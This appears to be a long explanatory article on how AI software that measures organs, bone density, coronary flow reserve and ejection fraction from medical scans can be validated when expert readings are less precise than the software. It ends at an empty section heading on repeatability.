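# Validating AI measurements that humans cannot reproduce: the case of quantitative medical imaging

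## What the software measures and why people cannot check it directly

Quantitative imaging derives numerical measurements from medical scans, which radiologists have traditionally judged by eye. A radiologist looking at an abdominal scan might report that the liver looks fatty or that a kidney seems enlarged. Software can use the same scan to measure the kidney's volume in millilitres, the density of the liver and the area of muscle around the spine, and some research systems also estimate the patient's risk of death. Many of these scans were ordered for an unrelated reason, and radiologists call reusing them this way opportunistic screening. The measurements are hard to validate because developers ordinarily test medical software by comparing it with a human expert, and for many of these quantities the expert is too slow, less precise than the software, or unable to produce a figure at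 all.

### From scan to number

A computed tomography (CT) scanner rotates an X-ray tube around the patient and records from many angles how much of the beam gets through. A computer works back from these recordings to a three-dimensional grid of numbers. Each cell of the grid is a voxel, the solid counterpart of a pixel, and its number gives the average attenuation of the tissue inside it, meaning how strongly that tissue weakens X-rays. The unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU), on a scale that puts water at 0 and air at −1000:

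HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

where μ is the attenuation coefficient of the material in the voxel. Fat comes out at around −100 and muscle somewhat above zero.

The grids are large. *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2022), which describes a widely used free program of the same name, lists a scan of the abdomen alone at 512 × 512 × 280 voxels, or about 73 million numbers. Voxels are seldom cubes. *Nationwide organ volume distributions and cross-sectional age-associated differences in abdominal CT* (Kikuchi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49,764 scans from Japanese hospitals, most with pixels between 0.5 and 1 mm wide but slices 5 to 7 mm thick. A voxel of 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 mm has a volume of about 2.5 cubic millimetres, so a millilitre of tissue fills roughly 400 voxels.

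Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces a grid of voxels, from the radio signals that hydrogen nuclei give off in a strong magnetic field. Wachinger, Renger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whole body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans* that MRI brightness values, unlike CT values, have no fixed physical scale. Organ volumes can still be measured on MRI because they depend on where an organ's boundary lies, not on how bright the organ is, and *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) extended the program to 80 structures on MRI. On CT, an organ's Hounsfield units still depend on how the scan is done. In the 351,915 CT examinations that Wachinger and colleagues assembled, an organ's attenuation shifted markedly when the patient had received contrast agent (an injected dye that brightens vessels and organs), and it usually fell as the voltage of the X-ray tube rose.

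Getting a measurement from the grid requires segmentation, which means marking which voxels belong to a given organ, tissue or tumour. The usual tool is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the network's labels come close to outlines that people have already drawn on scans. Wasserthal and colleagues trained a preliminary network on five patients, corrected its output by hand on further patients, and retrained it, repeating this until a person had reviewed the outlines on all 1,204 scans. They then trained a fresh network on 1,082 of the scans and tested it on 65. It labels 104 structures and takes a little over a minute on a small abdominal scan.

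After segmentation, the arithmetic is simple. The number of voxels in an organ times the volume of one voxel gives the organ's volume, and the mean of their Hounsfield units gives its attenuation. Muscle area takes a few more steps. In the pipeline of *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Body Composition Analysis Reveals Sex‐Specific Prognostic Markers*, a network locates the vertebrae, a script selects the slice through the middle of one of them, and the labelled pixels on that slice give the areas of muscle and fat. The opinion paper *Beyond BMI* (Pekar, Kantor and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with 91.2 cm² of muscle at the third lumbar vertebra, in the lower back. With pixels 0.7 mm wide, that would be about 18,600 pixels. Dividing the area by the square of the patient's height gave 32.3 cm²/m², below the paper's cut-offs for sarcopenia, or loss of muscle (38.9 for women and 55.4 for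 men). Each step can fail separately. Wasserthal and colleagues list mix-ups of neighbouring vertebrae among the typical errors, and in this pipeline such a mix-up would produce an accurate outline on the wrong slice.

### Measurand, bias and precision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, defined the field's vocabulary in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022). The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. Bias is the systematic difference between measured values and the true value. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree under stated conditions. The FDA took many of these terms from a working group of radiologists, statisticians and physicists. Kessler, Barnhart and colleagues explain the group's reasoning at length in *The emerging science of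 quantitative imaging biomarkers terminology and definitions* (2014).

*Accuracy of automated segmentation of gluteus and paraspinal muscles* shows why a study needs to specify its measurand, the quantity it intends to measure. The study compared TotalSegmentator with manual tracing in patients with hip osteoarthritis. For the right gluteus maximus, the large muscle of the buttock, the software's average volume was 421 cubic centimetres, 23% lower than the manual average of 546. Yet the correlations between the two methods for this muscle were 0.93 on one side of the body and 0.88 on the other. Kessler and colleagues warn that two methods can correlate highly while agreeing poorly, because a correlation coefficient captures only whether two sets of values rise and fall together along a line. The study still calls the software's results largely consistent with manual tracing, which is fair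 for the muscles beside the spine (289 against 284 cubic centimetres on the right) but hard to accept for the gluteus maximus. The hand-traced muscle also had the lower attenuation, 13 HU against 21, as one would expect if the people tracing it included more of the fat in and around the muscle. If so, the two methods had different measurands under the same name, and it makes little sense to ask which of them was wrong.

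Even if everyone agrees on the measurand, no number of repeated measurements can reveal bias. A single measurement can be written as Y = T + b + e, where T is the true value, b is the bias and e is a random error that averages out to zero. Subtracting one measurement of a patient from another cancels T and b, leaving only the difference between the two random errors, which reflects precision. FDA states, "If the true value is unknown, then bias cannot be evaluated." Kessler and colleagues add that only precision can then be evaluated. They also give the standard decomposition, in which the average squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Without a true value the bias term is unknown, so the scatter between repeats gives a lower bound on the total error but no upper bound.

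FDA allows a substitute, which is to evaluate the systematic difference from an accepted value, often an expert's tracing. But the expert has a bias too, so the average difference between software and expert is the software's bias minus the expert's. That difference would be zero if neither were biased or if both had the same bias. A shared bias is plausible because training pulls a network towards the habits of the people who drew its examples. If they tended to draw generously at the edges, the network will too, and it will agree closely with an expert who has the same habit.

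### Three ways past human ability

A trained person can make some measurements competently by hand, but not on every scan in a large study. Pekar and colleagues put the time to outline one abdominal slice by hand at 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, outlining a single slice from each of 100,000 scans would take 25,000 to 33,000 hours, or about twelve to seventeen years of full-time work. Whole organs take far longer. For *WORD* (2021), a collection of abdominal scans outlined entirely by hand, 16 organs took 1.2 to 2.6 hours per scan, plus 0.4 to 1.0 hours for checking and revision. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) describes running TotalSegmentator on 126,088 series of CT images from 26,194 patients, more than anyone could outline by hand.

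A person can measure a slight change in volume, but less precisely than software can. The median right kidney volume among the men in Kikuchi and colleagues' data was 134 ml. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 32 mm. If it grows by 3%, or 4 ml, its surface moves outward by about 0.3 mm, which is less than half the width of a typical pixel. The shift would be even smaller in a real kidney, which has more surface for its volume than a sphere. If a radiologist draws the outline one pixel further out on the second scan than on the first, that alone adds nearly 7% to the measured volume, more than twice the real change. Kessler and colleagues explain variability with a similar example, in which two radiologists get different volumes for the same tumour because one tends to include more voxels at the margin. Software applies the same fixed parameters to both scans, so its errors at the edge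 may well recur. As long as the scans are alike, those errors will largely cancel when one volume is subtracted from the other.

Other numbers cannot be read by eye. To judge whether a narrowed coronary artery is depriving the heart muscle of blood, cardiologists thread a wire with a pressure sensor past the narrowing. The pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it is the fractional flow reserve, and a value of about 0.8 or below counts as abnormal. *Computed Tomography Evaluation of Coronary Atherosclerosis* describes how software estimates this ratio without a wire, by applying the equations of fluid flow to the arteries shown on a CT scan. Hounsfield units do not measure pressure, so a radiologist can examine only the shape of the artery. In a trial of 103 patients that *FFR-CT* reviews, the computed ratio classified 84% of vessels correctly when checked against the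 wire measurement, compared with 59% for a reading of the narrowing on the CT itself.

This ratio also shows that a measurement can have almost no bias and still be imprecise. *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method*, which tested one way of solving the flow equations, found an average difference from the wire of just 0.006, but 95% of the individual differences lay between −0.144 and 0.155. A vessel at 0.80 by wire might therefore measure anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.95 on CT. This spread matters most near the threshold for treatment. According to *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification*, a systematic review of 908 vessels found an accuracy of 81.9% overall but only about 46% where the computed ratio fell between 0.70 and 0.80. With the cut-off at 0.80, more than half of the vessels flagged in that band were normal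 by wire. *Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* reports that the method discriminates strongly around the threshold, which is difficult to reconcile with an accuracy of 46%.

Risk of death is even harder to check. Pickhardt, Kattan and colleagues (2025) applied automated tools to abdominal scans from 123,281 adults and combined muscle, fat, bone density, calcium in the aorta and the state of several organs into a "biological age" meant to predict longevity. No instrument comparable to a pressure wire can check that prediction on the day of the scan, because the outcome has not happened yet.

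### Measuring, inferring and predicting

Measuring a feature in an image is different from predicting a patient's risk. In FDA's example, software compares two diameters of a narrowed blood vessel, say 1.5 mm at the narrowest point and 3 mm in the healthy stretch, and reports a stenosis (narrowing) of 50%. FDA's guidance covers this measurement. It does not cover linking that percentage to the probability of a cardiac event, which FDA treats as a matter for clinical validation. Kessler and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not count a score as a quantitative imaging biomarker if it combines several features to express current or future risk and represents no underlying biological quantity.

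Some software infers a quantity from its correlates, which falls between measuring and predicting. Healthcare in Europe describes a commercial tool that scores the risk of low bone mass from patterns on an ordinary chest X-ray. A dedicated scan can measure a patient's current bone density, but the tool bases its score on whatever patterns accompanied osteoporosis in its training images. If some of those patterns are signs of age, an old person with strong bones will get a high risk score. Such errors are harder to notice than a badly drawn outline because there is no outline to inspect. The computed flow ratio is also an inference, but it uses physics rather than statistical association to calculate pressure from the shape of an artery, so its assumptions are at least written down.

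The same number is often used as a measurement, as the basis for an inference and as a predictor. For example, the area of muscle at the third lumbar vertebra is a measurement. Calling the patient frail based on that area is an inference, and saying that the patient is more likely to die after an operation is a prediction. Evidence that the measurement is accurate doesn't show that the inference or prediction is correct. Software can measure the area to within 1% even if the area is a poor guide to frailty. With radiomic features, which are numbers computed by formula from the shape, brightness or texture of a region, it is often unclear which of these claims anyone is making.

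A prediction also differs from the other measurements because it has no true value for an individual patient. A patient given a 10% risk of a heart attack either has one or doesn't, and neither result shows that 10% was wrong. Checking the figure requires a group of patients. Of a thousand given a 10% risk, about a hundred should have a heart attack.

### What agreement with an expert leaves open

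Researchers usually check this software by comparing its results with a person's. For outlines, the common measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. Identical outlines score 1. Wasserthal and colleagues reported 0.943 on their test scans. *Metabolic phenotyping with computed tomography deep learning* reports 92.3% to 99.3% for a commercial program, with manual drawings by radiology experts as the "gold standard". An outline can score this high and still have a sizeable error. If it lies wholly inside the expert's outline and misses a tenth of the organ, it scores 0.95.

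Some studies have an expert look over the results instead. In *Prognostic value of initial and longitudinal changes in body composition*, a radiologist inspected every automatic outline and corrected 17 cases, or 3.7%. Inspection can catch obvious errors, such as a missing kidney, but FDA cautions that users may not readily detect modest errors or small biases.

When measuring scans by hand is possible but impractical, an expert's judgement is sound, though it covers only a sample. Even if none of 65 test scans shows a gross failure, such failures could affect up to 4.5% of similar scans, at 95% confidence. That would be nearly 16,000 examinations in a collection the size of Wachinger and colleagues', and the rate might be higher for scans from other hospitals or of sicker patients.

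When the expert is less precise than the software, the differences between their measurements mostly reflect the expert's error. If repeated hand tracings of a kidney scatter by 5% and the software's results by 1%, the differences between the two will scatter by √(5² + 1²), or 5.1%. Halving the software's error would reduce that figure only to 5.0%, a change too small for a study of ordinary size to detect. A more accurate program can even agree less with the expert than one that copies the expert's habitual errors.

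When experts cannot see what the software measures, they have no reading of their own to compare with its result. For flow reserve, researchers can compare the result with a pressure wire measurement instead, but only in patients whose doctors had some reason to thread a wire into the heart's arteries. Those patients are not typical of everyone who has a CT scan. To check a predicted risk of death, researchers have to wait years to see which patients die.

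Other kinds of evidence can do part of the expert's job. A stronger reference standard, such as the pressure wire or the consensus of several readers, brings the accepted value closer to the true one. Scanning the same patient twice shows how much the measurements scatter. Phantoms, which are physical or digital objects with known properties, can reveal bias, although FDA notes that they simplify and may not reflect how a device performs in the clinic. A negative control removes the supposed signal from the data, and if the method still works, it was relying on something else. Researchers can check predictions against later fractures and deaths, and can use a randomised trial to test whether patients fare better when their doctors act on the number. Hospitals that use the software every day also need a way to catch individual scans on which it has gone wrong.

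## Choosing a reference standard when experts are less accurate than the software

A reference standard is a good test of software if its errors are much smaller than the software's and have different causes. An expert's tracing may meet neither condition. Researchers have four broad options, listed here roughly from best to worst: a physical measurement of the organ, a better instrument, the consensus of several experts, and no reference.

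### From weighed organs to no reference

Pathologists can weigh a removed organ or measure its volume by water displacement. For bone, a laboratory can burn away everything except the mineral and weigh the ash. Nobody has to interpret an image, so these values share no errors with a human tracer or with software trained on the tracer's work. But the organ has to leave the body, which limits the comparison to transplants, other operations and autopsies. It also loses blood, so a removed liver can be smaller than the liver on the scan even if the segmentation was perfect. Ash weight gives the mineral in a whole piece of bone, whereas a CT program may report only the density of the spongy interior. Phantoms avoid the surgery but are simplified objects.

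Doctors can use a better instrument on living patients, though it is often invasive or slow. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods*, reserve the term "gold standard" for the most reliable method available, whose result researchers presume to be correct. They contrast it with commonly used methods that have a known bias or measurement error. FDA's term "reference value" is more permissive, meaning the true or accepted value, which can come from scientific theory, a standards organisation's work or a consensus. Readers therefore can't judge how good a reference is from its label alone.

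Human tracings rank lower because their errors often go unnoticed until another method disagrees. In *Validation of body composition parameters extracted via deep learning-based segmentation*, Hofmann, Heiliger and colleagues compared a pipeline built on TotalSegmentator with manual measurements in 337 patients who had cancer surgery. Three readers, two of them medical students, made the manual measurements under a radiologist's guidance. For the fat around the internal organs, the two methods correlated at 0.993, but the software's areas were smaller on average, mainly because the readers had selected fat by its range of Hounsfield units and included bowel contents in the same range. Anyone who took the manual values as the truth would have concluded that the software underestimates fat. In a subset of 163 patients, the software also made segmentation errors in 8, some of whom had unusual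 vertebrae.

### What a high Dice score can hide

Very different errors in volume can give the same Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by their combined size. *From Automated ECG Interpretation to Multimodal Cardiovascular Intelligence* describes a Dice score of about 0.92 for the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as strong agreement with experts. With a score of D, the smaller outline can be as little as D/(2 − D) of the size of the larger one. For 0.92 that is 85%, so the software's outline could be 15% too small, 17% too large, or the right size but slightly displaced. The same boundary error also lowers the score more for smaller structures. If an outline is 0.7 mm (about one pixel) too far out all around a sphere with the volume of a 134 ml kidney, the Dice score is 0.97. For a sphere 10 mm across, it is 0.81.

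Scoring software against one expert's outlines can even favor the less accurate software. Suppose that the true volume of a kidney is 134 ml and the expert always draws the boundary 0.7 mm too far out, which gives 143 ml. Software that reproduces the expert's outline exactly gets a Dice score of 1 although it overstates the volume by 7%, while software that finds the true boundary gets 0.97.

### The ceiling set by the expert's error

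Volumes have the same problem, and here a short derivation shows how large it is. If each measurement is again the true value T plus a bias b and a random error e, then T cancels when the expert's value E is subtracted from the software's value S:

S − E = (b_S − b_E) + (e_S − e_E)

The biases are constants, so they shift the average difference but add nothing to the scatter. If σ_S and σ_E are the standard deviations of the random errors, then

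Var(S − E) = σ_S² + σ_E² − 2 Cov(e_S, e_E)

When the errors are independent, the covariance in the last term is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two error variances.

Suppose the expert's error is 8 ml and the software's is 3 ml. The differences between their measurements have a standard deviation of √(64 + 9), or 8.5 ml. Software with no error would give 8.0 ml, the lowest value any software could achieve, so software with a 3 ml error is already close to the best possible result. Even if researchers knew that the expert's error was exactly 8 ml, and all errors followed a normal distribution, they would need about 900 patients for an 80% chance of distinguishing 8.5 from 8.0 ml at the usual 5% significance level.

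When a program's errors are not independent of the expert's, comparing the two can make the program look more accurate than it is. Suppose a cruder program has an error of 8 ml, as large as the expert's, but its errors correlate with the expert's at 0.9 because its developers trained it on that expert's tracings. The variance of the difference is 64 + 64 − 115.2, or 12.8, so the spread is 3.6 ml. In a comparison with this expert, the cruder program looks more than twice as good as the more accurate one.

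Averaging several experts' tracings gives a more accurate reference standard. If four tracers each have an independent error of 8 ml, their average has an error of 4 ml. Differences from that average would have a spread of 5.0 ml for software with a 3 ml error and 4.0 ml for perfect software, and detecting that gap takes a much smaller study than it would with a single tracer. But experts who trained together may make the same mistakes. If 5 ml of each tracer's 8 ml error is common to all four, the error of their average is 5.9 ml, and adding more tracers from the same department will not bring it below 5 ml.

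### Estimating three errors without the truth

With two methods, the scatter of the differences gives only the sum of two error variances. A third method makes it possible to separate them. Let A, B and C measure the same patients with independent errors:

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B²
Var(A − C) = σ_A² + σ_C²
Var(B − C) = σ_B² + σ_C²

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves 2σ_A², so

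σ_A² = ½ [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)]

Suppose the software (A) has an error of 3 ml, the expert (B) 8 ml, and a separate MRI measurement (C) 6 ml. The variances of the differences between them are 73 for A − B, 45 for A − C and 100 for B − C. Half of 73 + 45 − 100 is 9, and its square root is 3 ml, which is the software's error, calculated without knowing the true size of any kidney.

Suppose that developers trained A on B's tracings, and that the errors of A and B therefore have a correlation of 0.25 and a covariance of 6. Var(A − B) falls from 73 to 61. The formula then gives A an error variance of 3 instead of 9, which corresponds to an error of 1.7 ml instead of 3 ml. In general, it returns σ_A² minus the covariance. It also makes the MRI measurement look slightly worse than it is, at 6.5 ml, because A and B share errors that MRI does not. This mistake cannot be detected from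 the three variances alone. At a correlation of 0.5, however, the estimated variance for A becomes −3, which is impossible and therefore shows that something is wrong. If B and C share errors instead, for example because they are two experts from the same school, the formula overstates A's error.

The formula also assumes that all three methods use the same scale. If one of them records only 80 ml for every 100 ml of real difference between patients, T no longer cancels. A family of techniques called regression without truth drops this assumption. Liu and Jha describe the model, in which method k gives patient p the value

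value = u_k × T_p + v_k + noise

where u_k is the slope, v_k a constant bias, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The analyst assumes a form for the distribution of true values across patients and averages over every value that T could take. A search then finds the slopes, biases and noise levels that make the observed measurements most probable. The methods are ranked by the noise divided by the slope, since a method with a slope of 0.5 has to have its values doubled before use, and this doubles the noise as well.

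A bias common to all the methods can be detected only by assuming something about the true values. If every method overestimated every kidney's volume by 10 ml, the data would look the same as if the kidneys were 10 ml larger. *No-gold-standard evaluation of quantitative imaging methods in the presence of correlated noise* (2022) addresses shared random errors by adding their covariances to the model. But three methods yield only three variances and three covariances, and the model has more unknowns than that. The missing information has to come from the assumed shape of the distribution of true values, which nobody has observed.

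Liu and Jha used a simulation to test the correlated-noise version of regression without truth against an imperfect reference standard. They based the true values and three hypothetical methods on a realistic simulation of radiotracer uptake in patients with prostate cancer, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Comparison with the reference ranked the methods more reliably when the reference had little noise, but regression without truth did better once that noise passed a certain level. As Liu and Jha acknowledge, the simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions, so the result shows that the technique can beat a noisy reference, but not that it will in a hospital. The technique also needs many patients. *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements* (Liu and Jha, 2026) proposes reducing that number by combining patient data with measurements for which the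 truth is known, such as those from phantoms.

Latent class methods apply similar reasoning to yes-or-no results, such as whether a patient has osteoporosis. Three tests produce eight patterns of positive and negative results, and the frequencies of seven determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and each test's sensitivity (the share of diseased people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The equations can therefore have a solution, provided the tests err independently among the sick and among the healthy. When two tests miss the same early cases, the model tends to treat their negative results as evidence that those patients are healthy.

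### Bone density on CT and DXA

Doctors usually diagnose osteoporosis by dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), which sends X-rays at two energies through the body to calculate how much mineral is in their path. The patient's T-score is the number of standard deviations the result is above or below the average for young adults, and a score of −2.5 or below counts as osteoporosis. *Opportunistic computed tomography-based vertebral attenuation for osteoporosis screening* calls DXA the gold standard but warns that worn joints and calcified vessels can make the lower spine look denser than it is.

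DXA can mislead because it projects a solid bone onto a flat image. It reports grams of mineral per square centimetre, so a vertebra that is 20% thicker from front to back has a 20% higher result for bone of the same density. Calcium in the aorta, which runs in front of the spine, also adds to the total. Quantitative CT, which converts Hounsfield units into mineral density, can measure the spongy interior of a vertebra separately. *Comparison of QCT and DXA* describes a 71-year-old woman whose three DXA T-scores were all normal, between −0.1 and −0.8. Quantitative CT showed osteoporosis, and she already had two adjacent fractured vertebrae. One patient is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but her fractures support the CT result.

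*Opportunistic use of chest CT for screening osteoporosis* compared CT directly with DXA in patients with breast cancer. In 1,251 pairs of examinations, the rank correlation between DXA T-score and the attenuation of the first lumbar vertebra was 0.684. At a threshold of 100 HU, CT detected 74.0% of those with osteoporosis on DXA and was negative in 78.4% of the rest. At 110 HU, the figures were 83.9% and 70.1%. These percentages measure agreement with DXA, so some of CT's "false positives" may be people like the woman with the normal T-scores, but comparing the two methods alone cannot show how many.

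A much larger study avoids the comparison. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* (2026) reported on the study, which the journal *Radiology* had published as *Deep Learning-based Opportunistic CT Osteoporosis Screening and the Establishment of Normative Values* (2025). The researchers ran their software on 538,946 CT examinations of 283,499 patients, from 43 scanner models. Attenuation differed by 23% between tube voltages of 80 and 120 kilovolts, and the researchers developed a statistical correction for voltage and scanner model. NYU Langone Health (2025), where the radiologists work, says that radiologists "verified the findings for accuracy". The paper's abstract describes a narrower check, in which radiologists reviewed where the software had placed its measuring region in 1,496 vertebrae and agreed with more than 99% of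 the placements. Correct placement is necessary for a correct density measurement but does not guarantee one.

The abstract reports no comparison with DXA. Instead, the researchers set their thresholds from the prevalence of osteoporosis reported by the World Health Organization. If 20% of a group should have the disease, for example, they set the threshold so that 20% of the group fall below it. The share of diagnoses then matches the expected prevalence even if the wrong patients are diagnosed. Shuffling the density values at random among the patients would leave the same share below the threshold. The method still depends on DXA indirectly, because the World Health Organization's definition of osteoporosis is based on DXA T-scores.

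The software and the reference standard sometimes measure different bones. *Automated opportunistic screening for low bone mineral density* (Zhang, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,014 patients who had a CT scan of the head and a DXA scan within a year of each other. Any disagreement between the two measurements could come from an error in either method, a real difference between the skull and the rest of the skeleton, or bone loss between the scans.

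Fracture outcomes can help show whether an AI measurement or its reference standard is more accurate. EMJ's *WCO 2026* (2026) reports on an AI estimate of bone density that agreed closely with DXA and predicted fractures across all sites better than DXA did. The AI may have estimated density more accurately, or its estimate may also have reflected signs of age and frailty.

### Blood flow on CT and the pressure wire

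Fractional flow reserve has a far better reference, because a pressure wire measures it directly inside the artery. *How Do PET Myocardial Blood Flow Reserve and FFR Differ?* cites two large studies in which repeat readings a few minutes apart differed by less than 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each difference contains the errors of two readings, so the error of a single reading is about 0.02/√2, or 0.014.

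*Virtual Stenting Based on Fractional Flow Reserve Derived from Computed Tomography* compared CT with the wire in patients about to receive a stent. The average difference was 0.0005, and 95% of differences lay between −0.151 and 0.152, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.077. Subtracting the wire's variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.076 for the software. Nearly all the disagreement comes from CT, the reverse of the kidney example, so this kind of comparison would clearly show an improvement in the software.

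The wire's real error is probably larger than 0.014. Two readings made minutes apart share any fault in the sensor's position, and they cannot capture changes in the patient from week to week. Nobody has quantified those changes for the pressure ratio, because doctors will not repeat an invasive procedure on stable patients just to measure them. Blood flow measured by positron emission tomography (PET), which images an injected radioactive tracer, varied by about 10% on the same day and about 20% within two weeks. *How Do PET Myocardial Blood Flow Reserve and FFR Differ?* attributes the additional 10% to biology, but the biological part would be nearer 17%, because it is variances that add, not standard deviations. Even if the wire's error were 0.04, the software's would still be about 0.066.

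Even a good instrument requires a precise definition of the measurand. *Detecting lesion-specific ischemia in patients with coronary artery disease* took the CT value at several sites along the same vessels. At the 2 cm site, it matched the wire measurement almost exactly on average, but the lowest value anywhere in the vessel was 0.034 below the wire measurement. The same software's apparent bias therefore depended on where the value was read.

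Several trials have used the wire to judge whether CT classifies patients correctly. The NXT trial enrolled 254 patients referred for invasive angiography. *Current State of Computed Tomography Derived Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR-CT)* reports that the area under the curve, the probability that a diseased case ranks above a healthy one, was 0.90 for the computed ratio and 0.81 for the ordinary CT reading. *Diagnostic Performance of CT FFR* reports that in the CT-FFR CHINA trial, the ratio classified 88.8% of 366 vessels correctly, compared with 60.4% for the narrowing seen on CT. The PACIFIC study found an area under the curve of 0.94 for the computed ratio, the highest of any method it tested, but only among scans that the software could analyse. About a quarter of the scans were unusable, and the advantage shrank when the analysis included every patient.

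The same review cites audits from routine practice in which only about half of the positive results were correct. Poor images and referral patterns can contribute to this, but a low prevalence of abnormal flow could produce it alone. In a pooled analysis, the sensitivity was 80.9% and the specificity 83.1%. At those values, 83% of positive results will be correct if half of the patients tested have abnormal flow, as in the CHINA trial. If only one patient in six does, the figure falls to 49%. An excellent reference standard cannot fix this, because the wire and the scan are used in different groups of patients.

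### Ejection fraction and the blinded trial

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, among other things, who should have an implanted defibrillator, for which 35% is a common cut-off. A sonographer usually traces the chamber on an ultrasound video, and a cardiologist then reviews the tracing. Doctors don't ordinarily have a direct physical measurement of the ejection fraction to compare with the tracing, so the reference is another human reading.

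*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) made human readings more informative by having cardiologists correct tracings without knowing whether software or a sonographer had made them. The trial started with 3,769 ultrasound studies from one hospital in Los Angeles and excluded 274 in which the sonographers could not trace the chamber. It randomly assigned the other 3,495 to a first reading by software or by one of 25 sonographers. The software had been trained on 144,184 videos from a different hospital. Ten cardiologists reviewed the studies, each shown with one set of tracings, and corrected the tracings as they saw fit. When asked to guess the source, they were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure for the rest.

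The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the studies that began with AI and 27.2% of those that began with a sonographer. This was the trial's main result, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a cardiologist who leaves a number alone may have checked it carefully or may simply have found it plausible. The trial also shows that the first number strongly influenced the final one, which He and colleagues call an anchoring effect. In the sonographer group, the cardiologists' final values differed by an average of 3.8 points from the sonographers' values, but by 7.2 points from a different cardiologist's earlier report on the same videos.

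The earlier reports provide better evidence, since neither the software nor the trial's sonographers had influenced them. The final values differed from them by an average of 6.3 points in the AI group and 7.2 in the sonographer group, and by more than 5 points in 50.1% and 54.5% of studies respectively. These differences are large because they include the earlier cardiologist's own error, but random assignment makes that error about equal in the two groups, so it cancels when they are compared. The published means and standard deviations give a mean squared difference of about 75 in the AI group and 90 in the sonographer group. If the errors in the earlier and final readings are independent, the gap of 15 comes entirely from the final readings, which were therefore more accurate in the AI group. Randomisation cannot remove errors that the software shares with cardiologists. If the software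 learned cardiologists' common mistakes from its training videos, it would agree better with the earlier reports even where both were wrong.

The trial also gives a rough idea of the ceiling. If the two cardiologists' readings in the sonographer group were equally accurate and independent, each had an error of about √(90/2), or 6.7 points. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes another program that researchers compared with manual values in more than 14,000 studies. Its bias was −1.8 points, with limits of agreement of ±14.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.6. If the manual values had an error of 6.7 points, the program's own error was only about 3.6, even though those limits sound too wide for clinical use. This estimate isn't reliable, because the two figures come from different hospitals and any errors shared by the program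 and the manual readings would make the program's true error larger, but it illustrates how allowing for error in the reference can change a verdict.

*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) reviews other tests of software that measures echocardiograms. In one validation on 602 ultrasound studies, the software disagreed less with individual human readers than three readers disagreed among themselves, for all 23 measurements. This is a better criterion than simple agreement because, if errors are independent, software can meet it only by having a smaller error than the readers. The average squared gap is σ_S² + σ_E² between software and reader and 2σ_E² between two readers, where σ_S² and σ_E² are the mean squared errors of the software and a reader. A randomised crossover trial in Japan followed in 2026, with 585 screening examinations. AI assistance cut the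 average examination from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes while the number of measurements rose 3.4-fold. Cardiologists finalised the reports without knowing which method the sonographer had used, but the gains were more in efficiency than in accuracy.

Another 2026 study in the same review compared commercial AI platforms on the same 116 people. The platforms differed significantly on six of ten measurements, although they varied no more than human readers did. If two programs differ systematically, at least one is biased, even if each agrees well with its own panel of experts.

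### From agreement to accuracy

The argument that software is accurate because it agrees with experts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The software's values are close to the experts' values.
2. The experts' values are close to the truth.
3. So the software's values are close to the truth.

If the software is always within 10 ml of the expert and the expert is always within 15 ml of the truth, then the software is within 25 ml of the truth. That limit is wider than the expert's own, so this reasoning can rule out gross errors but can never show that the software is better than the expert. Yet FDA recommends that manufacturers who claim greater accuracy than manual methods support the claim by comparing their device's values with those of expert users. Such a comparison can support the claim only with additional evidence, such as a third method or a measure of how much the experts disagree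 among themselves, and only if the errors are independent.

Each premise can also fail. Studies often support the first with a correlation or a Dice score, neither of which shows that the values are close, and they may leave out the scans that nobody could measure. The second can fail because experts share an error, as when Hofmann and colleagues' manual measurements included bowel contents, or because they make random errors, as the 7-point gaps between cardiologists show.

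A good argument for using expert agreement as the standard is that doctors' treatment rules came from expert measurements. Defibrillator trials, for example, enrolled patients based on ejection fractions that people had read. Suppose those readers overestimated by 3 points on average. A patient with a true value of 33% would have been measured at 36% and excluded from a trial with a 35% cut-off. Perfectly accurate software would report 33%, so the patient would qualify for a device that the trial never tested on such people. When doctors apply such a cut-off, matching the experts' bias is more useful than removing it, at least until someone recalibrates the cut-off.

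The reply applies only to bias. Scatter of 6 or 7 points in the readings behind a treatment rule does not make the rule work better, so developers have good reason to match the experts' average while reducing the scatter. Researchers can measure much of that scatter without a reference standard by scanning the same patient twice.

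## Repeatability and reproducibility: whether a measurement agrees with itself

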